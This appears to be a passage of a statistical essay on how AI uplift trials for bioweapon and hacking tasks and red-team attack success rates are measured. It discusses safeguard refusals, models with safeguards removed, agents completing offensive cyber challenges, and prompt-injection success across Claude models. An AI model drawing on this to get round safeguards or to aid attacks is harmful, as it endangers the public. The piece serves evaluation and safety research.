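risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p + p × odds ratio).

With p = 0.05, the odds ratio of 4.16 becomes a risk ratio of about 3.6 (4.16 ÷ 1.158), and its interval of 2.63 to 6.87 becomes about 2.4 to 5.3. The headline therefore overstates the relative gain, though the gain is large on either scale.

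The error would matter more on easier questions. The same odds ratio implies very different changes, depending on how often people succeed without AI:

| Success without AI | Success with AI, if the odds ratio is 4.16 | Risk ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 13 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 | 31 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 | 31 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 | 14 |

Zhang and colleagues use a different scale elsewhere in the paper. They say that scores on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical work with pathogens, increased about fourfold. That is the ratio of the average score with AI (0.413) to the average without it (0.104). If these scores are read as success rates, the odds ratio is about 6.1, well above the overall odds ratio of 4.16. A reader who compared "4.16×" overall with "4×" on this test would wrongly think the test was typical.

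The choice of scale also affects comparisons with the Active Site trial. In percentage points, the gains were similar, at about 12 in Zhang and colleagues' study and 13.6 for cell culture in the Active Site trial. The odds ratio of 4.16 in the first study is much larger than the risk ratio of 1.25 for cell culture in everyone randomised, mainly because few novices could answer the questions without AI, while more than half of the control arm succeeded at cell culture. The ratios alone therefore don't show that AI helped several times as much on a computer as in the laboratory, although the outcomes are not interchangeable and the cell culture estimate is much less certain.

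### Whose accuracy rose?

The 4.16 combines results from two groups of people who did different work:

| | Written and multiple-choice tasks | Coding and agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English and film | 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program in Python |
| Tasks per person | Many, over two months | Usually one |
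| Assignment | Each person alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it | Each person was randomly assigned to work with AI or without it |
| Pay | $28 an hour | $50 an hour |

Alternation suits such a small group because it compares each person with and without AI, which removes most of the effect of differences in ability. But the order was fixed instead of random, so participants could know which condition came next. They could also use what they learned with AI on a later task without it, which would raise the control scores and make the measured effect too small.

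The number of answers can also make the sample look larger than it is. The study's plan implies about 390 attempts at the written and multiple-choice tasks, but only ten people made them. More questions would make the estimate more precise for those ten people but would reveal little about how other novices would do. Most of the ten were in-person staff, and some participants in the study had experience prompting or evaluating language models, which may have made them better than a typical novice at getting useful answers from AI.

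AI raised scores on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which the control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given both groups the key scientific paper, so neither had to find it. If they are right, some of AI's benefit on other tasks came from finding information, and giving the control group a good reading list would have reduced the measured uplift.

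The two studies also tested different versions of the treatment. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants used models whose safeguards sometimes led to refusals. In the second study, 89.6% of the people with AI gave no indication that they had struggled to get past the safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards rarely stopped these participants, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce such use. But the study cannot estimate how much the safeguards reduced uplift, because no group used the same models without them.

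### Trials by companies and governments

AI companies began running smaller trials before either of these studies. In January 2024, OpenAI published an early one, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*. Anthropic then ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and later ones in which trained biologists wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) published a result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025.

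| Trial | Who took part | What they produced | Comparison | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | Answers about stages of creating a biological threat | Internet only | Accuracy rose by less than one point out of ten, which was not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Small groups of novices | A plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Internet only | The AI group's average score was about 2.5 times as high |
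| AI Security Institute (2025) | Non-experts | A written protocol for recovering a virus | Internet only | AI made a feasible protocol "almost five times" as likely |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | PhD-level biologists, 10 with AI and 11 without | A written protocol for recovering a virus | Internet only | 1.97-fold uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | PhD-level biologists, 12 with this model, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 6 without AI | A written protocol for recovering a virus | Internet only, and the earlier model | Significantly better protocols than with the internet only; 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |

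None of these trials included laboratory work by the participants, so they all measure effects on what people can write. Their ratios are not comparable, because Anthropic's 2.5 compares average scores, whereas the AI Security Institute's "almost five times" compares the chances of producing a feasible protocol. The institute's headline also leaves out the success rate without AI. A fivefold increase could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, with very different implications for risk.

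A higher score need not mean a greater chance of success. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 2.3 fewer of these than participants with Opus 4.6, so their written protocols were better. But a protocol with two critical failures still fails, and no participant produced a complete one. Every group would have scored zero if the trial had counted only complete protocols.

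The earlier trial of Opus 4.5 had a similar result. The reported uplift was nearly twofold, but participants with AI still averaged 5.6 critical failures. A twofold uplift in score does not mean that someone is twice as likely to succeed. The scores are still useful because they can show that models are improving before anyone produces a working protocol, which a yes-or-no outcome would miss.

Comparisons between Anthropic's models need care because the trial conditions differed. Participants with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5, but this does not establish that the newer model was less helpful. The Opus 4.6 group had three days to complete the work, while the Opus 4.5 group had four. Everyone had 16 hours of working time, but spreading it over more days may have helped. The groups were also small, and the description of the Mythos Preview trial omits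 how Anthropic assigned people to them.

The treatment also differed from the model most users would encounter, because Anthropic gave participants a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview with the safeguards removed. This is a sensible way to measure what the model could contribute if safeguards failed. The effect with working safeguards is a separate estimand and could be much smaller.

### Who took part, and whom the threshold is about

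Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon. The second, CB-2, concerns more capable groups, such as teams with expert support, and novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

The virus protocol trial provides evidence about known weapons, but its participants had PhD-level training. Their failure to write a complete protocol suggests that less experienced people would probably fail too. The trial does not show how much uplift those people would get from AI, because a trained biologist may already know some of what a beginner would learn from the model, or may be better at spotting its mistakes.

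Some of Anthropic's evidence about uplift comes from expert judgement instead of a comparison between groups. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview and rated its uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. Each expert had to imagine how the work would have gone without the model. Experts may be good at imagining this, but developers in METR's early-2025 experiment believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

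The word "uplift" can refer to different comparisons within one document. Anthropic says it measures uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Its trial compared Mythos Preview with the internet alone and with Opus 4.6, a model released the same year as Mythos Preview. The comparison with the internet is closer to Anthropic's definition, while the comparison with Opus 4.6 estimates what the new model adds for someone who already has a recent one.

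In a later system card, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of the CB-2 threshold, though less clearly than earlier models. Anthropic also thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports the same two conclusions about the thresholds, again with some uncertainty.

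These are judgements, based on several kinds of evidence, about what a model could do for a type of person, rather than estimates of an average effect. A model can reach CB-1 even if no trial has shown that the average novice succeeds more often with it. Nor does a large average gain on written questions settle whether a model has reached either threshold.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and blocks some biological tasks, while Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted users. A trial of one would therefore not directly estimate the uplift from the other.

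## Do novices gain more than experts, and can the trials show it?

Anthropic's two thresholds for biological risk concern people with different levels of skill, so it matters who gains most from AI. Several studies report that AI helps novices more than experts, and the evidence is fairly good in customer support. In a RAND trial of hacking, novices also gained more than technical participants, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. Other studies find that skilled people gain more, or that AI harms the less skilled.

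### How large a trial has to be

The effect on novices and the effect on experts are both conditional average treatment effects (CATEs). To test whether they differ, researchers subtract one from the other:

(novices with AI − novices without AI) − (experts with AI − experts without AI).

Statisticians call this difference an interaction. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why it is much harder to estimate than an average effect. Suppose that a trial has N participants, half of them novices, and gives AI to half of each group. Results vary with the same standard deviation, σ, in all four cells. The average effect compares two groups of N/2 people, so its standard error is

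√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction combines four groups of N/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the interaction, which is the difference between the effects on novices and experts, is twice that of the average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so a trial needs four times the sample to detect an interaction as large as the average effect. If the interaction is half as large, the trial needs sixteen times the sample.

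| Gain for novices | Gain for experts | Average effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 15 points | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 points | 10 points | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 points | 0 points | 20 | 40 | The same |

In the first row, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If the estimated interaction is statistically significant, it will on average be more than three times too large. If only a fifth of the participants are experts, the standard error of the interaction is 25% larger than with an even split, which makes both problems worse.

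Researchers sometimes skip this test and conclude that two groups differ because the effect is significant in one and not in the other. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons so many studies of interactions seem to have worked. Suppose that novices gain 20 points and experts gain 10, each with a standard error of 8. Only the novices' gain is significant, but the difference between the groups is 10 points with a standard error of 11, so it could easily be due to chance.

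Many AI trials can barely detect an average effect. Cui and colleagues report that less experienced developers gained more from GitHub Copilot, but their average effect of 26% had a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The standard error for the difference in effect between two equal halves of that sample would be about 20 points.

### RAND's trial of hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three "attack chains", each a series of questions leading to a complete simulated attack. Half could use AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without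 AI.

Most of the estimated effects on completing an attack chain were not statistically significant at any skill level. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

The 13-point difference between these gains establishes little. If the two groups were equal in size and about a fifth of the participants completed the chain, the difference would have a standard error of roughly 13 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to +38. A trial would need about 1,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points, or 1,900 if half of them completed the chain. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call the difference "limited evidence" that novices gain more. The Active Site trial's null subgroup tests are no more informative,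 since only nine people completed the core tasks.

Novices' measured gains from AI were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. This is plausible, but AI may have helped just as much with the later steps. If AI gets weaker participants past the first questions, the people who reach the later ones with AI will be less skilled on average than those who reach them without it. Comparing the two groups at that stage would then understate how much AI helps.

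Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those (about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. The 18- and 5-point gains are effects of access to models with safeguards on. Without safeguards, the effects could be larger, and the gap between the groups could change. For example, if technical participants asked for attacks more explicitly and met more refusals, the safeguards would account for part of their smaller gain.

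### Points or ratios?

Even a very large trial might not give a single answer to who gains more, because the answer can depend on the scale. Novices often start near the floor, where almost everyone fails, and experts near the ceiling, where almost everyone succeeds. Here are two invented tasks:

| Task and group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
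| Hard task, novices | 2% | 8% | 6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Hard task, experts | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Easy task, novices | 40% | 70% | 30 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| Easy task, experts | 90% | 98% | 8 | 1.09 | 5.4 |

On the hard task, experts gain more in percentage points, but novices have the larger risk ratio and odds ratio. On the easy task, novices gain more in percentage points and have the larger risk ratio, but experts have the larger odds ratio. AI halves the novices' failure rate on that task, from 60% to 30%, but cuts the experts' by four-fifths.

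Percentage points are the useful scale for estimating how many more attacks would succeed, because multiplying the percentage-point gain by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. AI would add 60 successes among a thousand novices attempting the hard task and 200 among a thousand experts.

Completion rates on RAND's harder attack chains were near zero for all groups. A chatbot could have considerably improved the work of both novices and technical people without enabling anyone to finish, so the small effects on these chains are not evidence that AI helps the two groups equally. The easiest chain could have had the opposite problem. If 95% of technical participants would have completed it without AI, their completion rate could have risen by at most 5 percentage points.

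The scale matters much less when one group gains and the other does not. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices and 24 experts tried to work out what two compiled programs did. Each person had AI features for one program, chosen at random, and worked on the other without them. AI raised the novices' comprehension by about 98%, to the experts' level, while the experts' comprehension hardly changed. Novices gained more in both absolute and relative terms. However, participants reported their own expertise, and Basque and colleagues recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts who had already used AI for this kind of work. Novices without that experience might have gained less.

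### Comparing only those who finished

Aguirre and colleagues also report that, among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither difference is statistically significant. Both comparisons could also be biased, even in a bigger sample, because AI can change who finishes, just as it changed which tasks developers finished in METR's late-2025 experiment.

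Suppose that 10% of novices would finish a challenge with or without AI, 20% would finish only with AI, and 70% would not finish either way. The table gives two possible sets of finishing times:

| Novices | Share | Time without AI | Time with AI, case A | Time with AI, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would finish either way | 10% | 4 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Would finish only with AI | 20% | Do not finish | 7 hours | 1 hour |
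| Would not finish either way | 70% | Do not finish | Do not finish | Do not finish |
| **Average among finishers** | | **4 hours** | **5.7 hours** | **2 hours** |

In case A, AI saves an hour for everyone who would have finished anyway and helps twice as many others finish. Finishers with AI still take 42% longer on average than finishers without it, because the extra finishers are slow. In case B, AI saves no time for those who would have finished anyway, but finishers with AI appear to be twice as fast. The extra finishers could, for example, have copied a solution from the model while the more capable novices worked through the problem themselves.

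An estimand that avoids this problem is the effect on those who would finish either way. Let F(1) and F(0) be 1 if a person would finish with and without AI, and let T(1) and T(0) be the times that person would take. The effect is the average of

T(1) − T(0), among people for whom F(1) = F(0) = 1.

Among novices who would finish both with and without AI, the effect of AI on finishing time is −1 hour in case A and zero in case B. The effect is undefined for the other novices because they lack at least one of the two finishing times. Like the LATE, this is a principal-stratum effect, so researchers cannot see who belongs to the group.

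They can at least bound the effect. If AI never stops anyone from finishing, every finisher in the control arm would also have finished with AI, so the 4-hour average covers the people who would finish either way. In the AI arm, 30% finish, and a third of these would have finished without AI, but they could be the fastest third or the slowest third. In case A, the fastest third took 3 hours and the slowest took 7, so the effect lies somewhere between one hour saved and three hours lost, and the data do not show whether AI made these novices faster.

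On the easiest attack chain, AI seems to have increased the number of finishers more among novices than among technical participants, so this selection may affect the two groups' speedups differently. The gap between those speedups, 2.2 and 1.4, could appear even if AI saved both groups the same proportion of their time.

Researchers can also keep everyone in the analysis by counting non-finishers as having used all the time allowed. With an eight-hour limit, AI lowers the average time from 7.6 hours to 7.3 in case A and to 6.2 in case B. This average combines the effects of finishing more often and finishing sooner, but it compares the groups that randomisation created.

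In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues make a similar restriction in a study of 38 novices attempting eight hacking tasks. With AI-generated code, participants got about 0.9 steps further than with the internet alone (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). They also found that weaker performers closed 47% of their gap to the top performers, but this figure covers only participants who completed tasks in both settings. Ordinary variation could also explain part of this narrowing if the researchers ranked people by the same scores they used to measure the gap.

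### When an agent does the work

In June 2026, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), in which AI attempted the same challenges with almost no human help. The researchers used Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process stalled. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target system.

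This follow-up study has a different estimand from the trial. The trial estimated how access to chatbots changed what people could do in up to eight hours, while the follow-up measured what an agent can do with minimal supervision. The follow-up had no novice participants and no control group, so the conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code could solve these challenges is an inference, though a reasonable one given how little the researchers contributed.

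If the inference is right, it also changes what a comparison of novices with experts means. When an agent succeeds whoever is using it, a group's uplift equals its failure rate without AI. Novices would then gain more than technical people on the easiest challenge because they failed it more often. On the harder challenges, which almost nobody could complete without AI, both groups would gain nearly 100 percentage points. The 2025 chatbots had barely helped either group on those challenges, so within months of the trial's end, its small effects were a poor guide to the risk.

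Sperisen and colleagues note that their targets had no active defenders, and call for tests that include defenders. Agents have since beaten much harder targets. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra defeated the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute had built.

A human can still add something to a weaker agent. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people with hacking experience spent eight hours looking for weaknesses in a test network. The researchers matched them in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. They also ran the same agent once on its own:

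| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Found a weakness on an internal machine | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |

Adding a person to the agent did not seem to improve the score, but most of the people with AI got into the internal network, and the agent alone did not. That agent was run only once, though, and another run might have gone differently.

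The highest individual score was 158 without AI and 135 with it. Nobody knows what the top scorer would have scored with AI, so this does not show that AI fails to help the best hackers. Matching by experience made the two arms more alike, but researchers would have to compare the gains of experienced pairs with those of less experienced pairs to learn whether experience changes the effect.

### Customer support and small businesses

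The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers most comes from a software company's customer-support staff. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents as the company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Access raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 0.5 more issues per hour, a 36% increase, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. The most skilled agents' resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. As in the reverse-engineering study, the weaker group gained more in both absolute and relative terms.

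Managers at the company decided who got the assistant and when, so access was not randomised. The agents they chose were already resolving more issues than those who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared how each agent's output changed after getting access with how other agents' output changed over the same period. A pilot randomised about 50 agents and gave similar results for average productivity, but the researchers did not know who was in its control group, so they had to use all untreated agents as the comparison.

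Agents with unusually poor results before they got the assistant might have improved anyway, as in the Alibaba trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found that output rose at every skill level after the assistant arrived, with no sign of the strongest agents falling back. This is reassuring but not decisive, because agents also improve with experience, which could hide such a fall. Their results by length of service are more convincing, because length of service is not a noisy measure of performance. Agents with less than a month's service resolved 0.7 more issues per hour, while those with more than a year's service showed no gain.

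A trial in Kenya found the reverse pattern. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 owners of small businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops. According to Columbia Business School, half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and the others received written business guides. The researchers tracked revenues and profits for about two and a half months.

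The average effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But in a later version of the paper, owners whose businesses had been struggling did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If each group is half the sample, the average gain is 2.5%, and a reader who saw only the average might conclude that the assistant was harmless.

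The sixteen-times rule does not apply here, because it holds only when the interaction is half the size of the average effect. With effects of −10% and +15%, the interaction is ten times the average effect, so detecting it takes only a twenty-fifth of the sample needed to detect the average. The gap between the groups was still modest, at nearly 0.25 standard deviations. A single comparison of 640 people would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.16, although repeated surveys and adjustment for earlier performance can reduce that. The evidence that a gap exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the loss or the gain.

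Otis and colleagues randomised access, so drift back towards the average should affect both arms alike and cannot explain the result. They also found that weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. According to Columbia Business School, the weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while the stronger ones chose advice that suited their business.

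### Where skilled people gain more

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in education, suggests that this split arises because AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good, and widens them when users have to decide which output to trust. This fits customer support and the Kenyan trial, but the freedom to choose which advice to follow cannot explain the split by itself. The customer-support agents were also free to ignore the assistant, and followed only 38% of its suggestions on average. The more important difference may be that its suggestions were usually safe to follow.

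Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, likewise found that gains depended on judgement. In their experiment, participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. Participants who were good at getting useful answers from AI and checking them gained most, while those who were bad at it gained little or did worse. This complicates comparing novices with experts, because a novice in the subject may be skilled at using AI. The finding is a valid subgroup result only if researchers can measure that skill without using anything the treatment affects.

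Evidence that experts gain more at hacking is weaker. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) describes a competition run by the training company Hack The Box, in which AI seemed to help experienced teams and hold back less skilled ones. But the comparison between the 120 teams that used AI agents and the 958 that did not was not randomized, so skilled teams that used agents may differ from other skilled teams in many ways. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) suggests one way that expertise could help. At a live event, experts wrote more detailed prompts, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks.

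The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in sales that also seemed to favour skilled staff. AI screened out uninterested customers and passed the rest to human staff. Less skilled staff then took longer, while skilled staff kept or improved their speed. But AI had changed which customers the staff dealt with, so the slower times have the same problem as RAND's finishing times. They do not show that less skilled staff would have taken longer with the same customers.

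Who gains more can also depend on when researchers measure the outcome. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among senior lawyers, and juniors showed no average gain. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), by contrast, AI helped less educated participants most while they had it, and they still did slightly better than the control group, by about 0.17 standard deviations, after losing access.

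## What is averaged in a red-team success rate?

A red-team study usually reports the share of attacks on one model that succeed, which is a simpler number than an uplift trial reports. That share depends heavily on how the testers measured it. In tests on 40 coding scenarios, the attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 was 0.56% in Anthropic's July 2026 system card. In September, Anthropic reported 2.68% for the same model. The rate probably rose because the product under test had changed, since safety classifiers now sent 57% of the requests to an older model. Anthropic also reported that a stronger attacker raised the rate to 90.93%.

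### The definition

Suppose that an attacker, a, tries k times to make a model do the forbidden thing that a prompt, x, asks for. A judge, which may be a person or a program, marks each reply as a success or a failure. Let p(x, a) be the chance that the judge marks a single try as a success. This chance is rarely exactly 0 or 1, because a model's replies vary at random. If the tries are independent, the attack success rate is

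ASR(k) = the average, over prompts and attackers, of 1 − [1 − p(x, a)]^k.

With one try per prompt, the success rate is the average of p(x, a). With several tries, it is the share of prompts on which at least one try succeeds, so it counts goals achieved rather than successful attacks.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the success rate as an estimate and ask what its estimand is. To define the estimand, researchers have to state what counts as success, which harmful goals they are averaging over, and what the attackers know and can do. In the studies that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed, definitions were often ambiguous, and the published code often left out the calculation.

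Researchers sample only some of what goes into the average:

| Part of the rate | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|
| The model's random replies | Sampled, by running the model repeatedly |
| Prompts or scenarios | Written or selected by hand |
| Attackers | Recruited, or a single automated program |
| Judge | Chosen by the researchers |
| Number of tries, k | Chosen by the researchers |

Running the model more often reduces only the error from the first row. In September, an automated attacker made 200 tries against Claude Fable 5.1 in each of the 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% succeeded. If all 8,000 tries were independent, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points. But tries within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the standard error could be as high as 4.6 points if the 40 scenarios were a random sample of those that matter. The testers did not choose them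 at random, so even the larger figure leaves out error from their selection.

### One try or many

Imagine two models that each fail on 5% of single tries. Model A fails 5% of the time on every prompt. Model B fails half the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the others. After ten tries, an attacker has breached A on 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of prompts, but B on only 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^10), or about 10%. Model C, which fails 2% of the time on every prompt, shows that the ranking can reverse:

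| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5% on every prompt | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| B: 50% on a tenth of prompts | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| C: 2% on every prompt | 2% | 18% | 87% |

C is safer than B against an attacker who tries once, but less safe against one who tries six or more times.

A single-try rate, r, therefore says little about a persistent attacker. With independent tries, the rate after k tries can lie anywhere from r, if each prompt always fails or never does, to 1 − (1 − r)^k, if the failures are spread evenly. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports an automated attacker's results in 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before acting, 0.43% of single tries succeeded. An even spread would imply that 200 tries breach about 58% of scenarios. The actual figure was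 21%, or three scenarios, so the failures were concentrated. (The formula is only approximate here, because the attacker refined its attacks between tries.)

In a similar test of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded on a larger share of tries with thinking (7.14%) than without it (6.21%), but breached fewer of the 14 scenarios (seven with thinking and nine without). A difference of two scenarios could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence about the effect of thinking.

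Chouldechova and colleagues found a much larger mismatch in a published comparison of two attack methods. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. They generated 392 replies to each prompt with their own method and judged the most promising one, but judged a single reply per prompt for the rival. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two rates do not show which method is better.

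Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of that study on Llama 2, an old model from Meta, with settings that made its replies more or less varied. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% at most settings. The 49-try rate rose as the replies became more varied, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The failures were spread over more prompts with little change in the average, as in the difference between models B and A.

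Comparing rates at different values of k, the number of tries, can sometimes show which model is easier to attack. In its July card, Anthropic points out that one try against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than fifteen tries against Opus 5 (2.0%). Extra tries can only raise a rate, so this comparison understates the gap between the models. Sol's rate was about 15 times Opus 5's when both were given one try and 10 times when both were given fifteen.

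### Attacks found against one model

Red-teamers often develop attacks against one model and then reuse them on others, which biases the comparison against the first model. Suppose that, of 1,000 possible attacks, 100 work on model A, 100 work on model B, and 40 of these work on both. If red-teamers practise on A and keep the 100 attacks that work, the success rate of this collection is 100% on A and 40% on B, although the models are equally vulnerable. If they had practised on B, the rates would be reversed. If they searched equally hard against both and pooled the 160 attacks they found, the success rate would be 62.5% on each model.

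The Mythos Preview card makes such a comparison. Professional red-teamers developed prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads while doing a task) against Claude Opus 4.6 in 148 web-browsing environments. With ten tries in each environment, the attacks succeeded at least once in 80.41% of environments against Opus 4.6, 55.41% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68% against Mythos Preview.

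Anthropic warns that attacks developed on Opus 4.6 may miss weaknesses specific to Mythos Preview. The comparison between Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview is fairer, since the red-teamers practised on neither, but the model with less in common with Opus 4.6 still has an advantage. In July, attacks in a newer browser test breached Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the same line, in 71 of 129 environments. Both the model and the test had changed, so this result does not refute the 0.68% figure, but it is a good reason not to treat that figure as typical of the line.

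The security company Gray Swan runs public prompt injection competitions and builds a benchmark from the attacks that work on several models. Models that the competitors targeted tend to do worse on the benchmark, so in September Anthropic stopped reporting results for them. The benchmark still tests the remaining models with atypical attacks, chosen because they work on several models. Models that resemble the targeted ones may also still be at a disadvantage.

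The benchmark also changes over time. Opus 5's attack success rate after fifteen tries was 2.0% in July, with 1,130 attacks, and 4.8% in September, with 1,804. The September test also had Anthropic's classifiers switched on. Because the test changed, the higher rate doesn't show that the model became less safe.

Prompt sets can also include requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a large study by Chu and colleagues and found that they included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one asked for something that clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A high success rate on such prompts partly measures how often a model answers reasonable questions.

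### Whose attacks?

Professional red-teamers are a selected group, like the PhD biologists in Anthropic's uplift trials. They have skill, time and a reason to keep trying, whereas most users never attack a model. The 80.41% success rate against Opus 4.6 therefore doesn't measure an average user's chance of success or the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong.

It is not an upper bound either, because a better attacker may come along. An automated browser test had found almost no successful attacks on Opus 4.6 before the professionals began, though they also worked in more complex environments. The September coding tests are clearer evidence, because the scenarios stayed the same. Gray Swan trained a new automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the share of successful tries rose for every model:

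| Model, with thinking | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 went from second-best to worst, so the results do not support a general ranking of these models.

In other respects, the test was easier for the attacker than real life. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the 40 scenarios used in the test and gave each 200 tries per scenario. Real attackers usually do not know the details of their target, and repeated tries make them easier to detect. The rates could therefore be too high for a typical criminal and too low for a future expert.

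The figures for Fable 5.1 also combine two models. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered it instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The combined rate of 56.9% is the relevant one for a user. The zero for Fable 5.1 alone does not show how it would have handled the requests that went to Opus 4.8, because the classifiers selected which requests it answered.

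### Errors by the judge

If α is the true success rate for single tries, the measured rate is on average

(share of successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly marks as successes) × (1 − α).

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one seem easier to attack than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of successes and wrongly flagged 16% of failures on the first model, but caught 90% of successes and wrongly flagged 30% of failures on the second.

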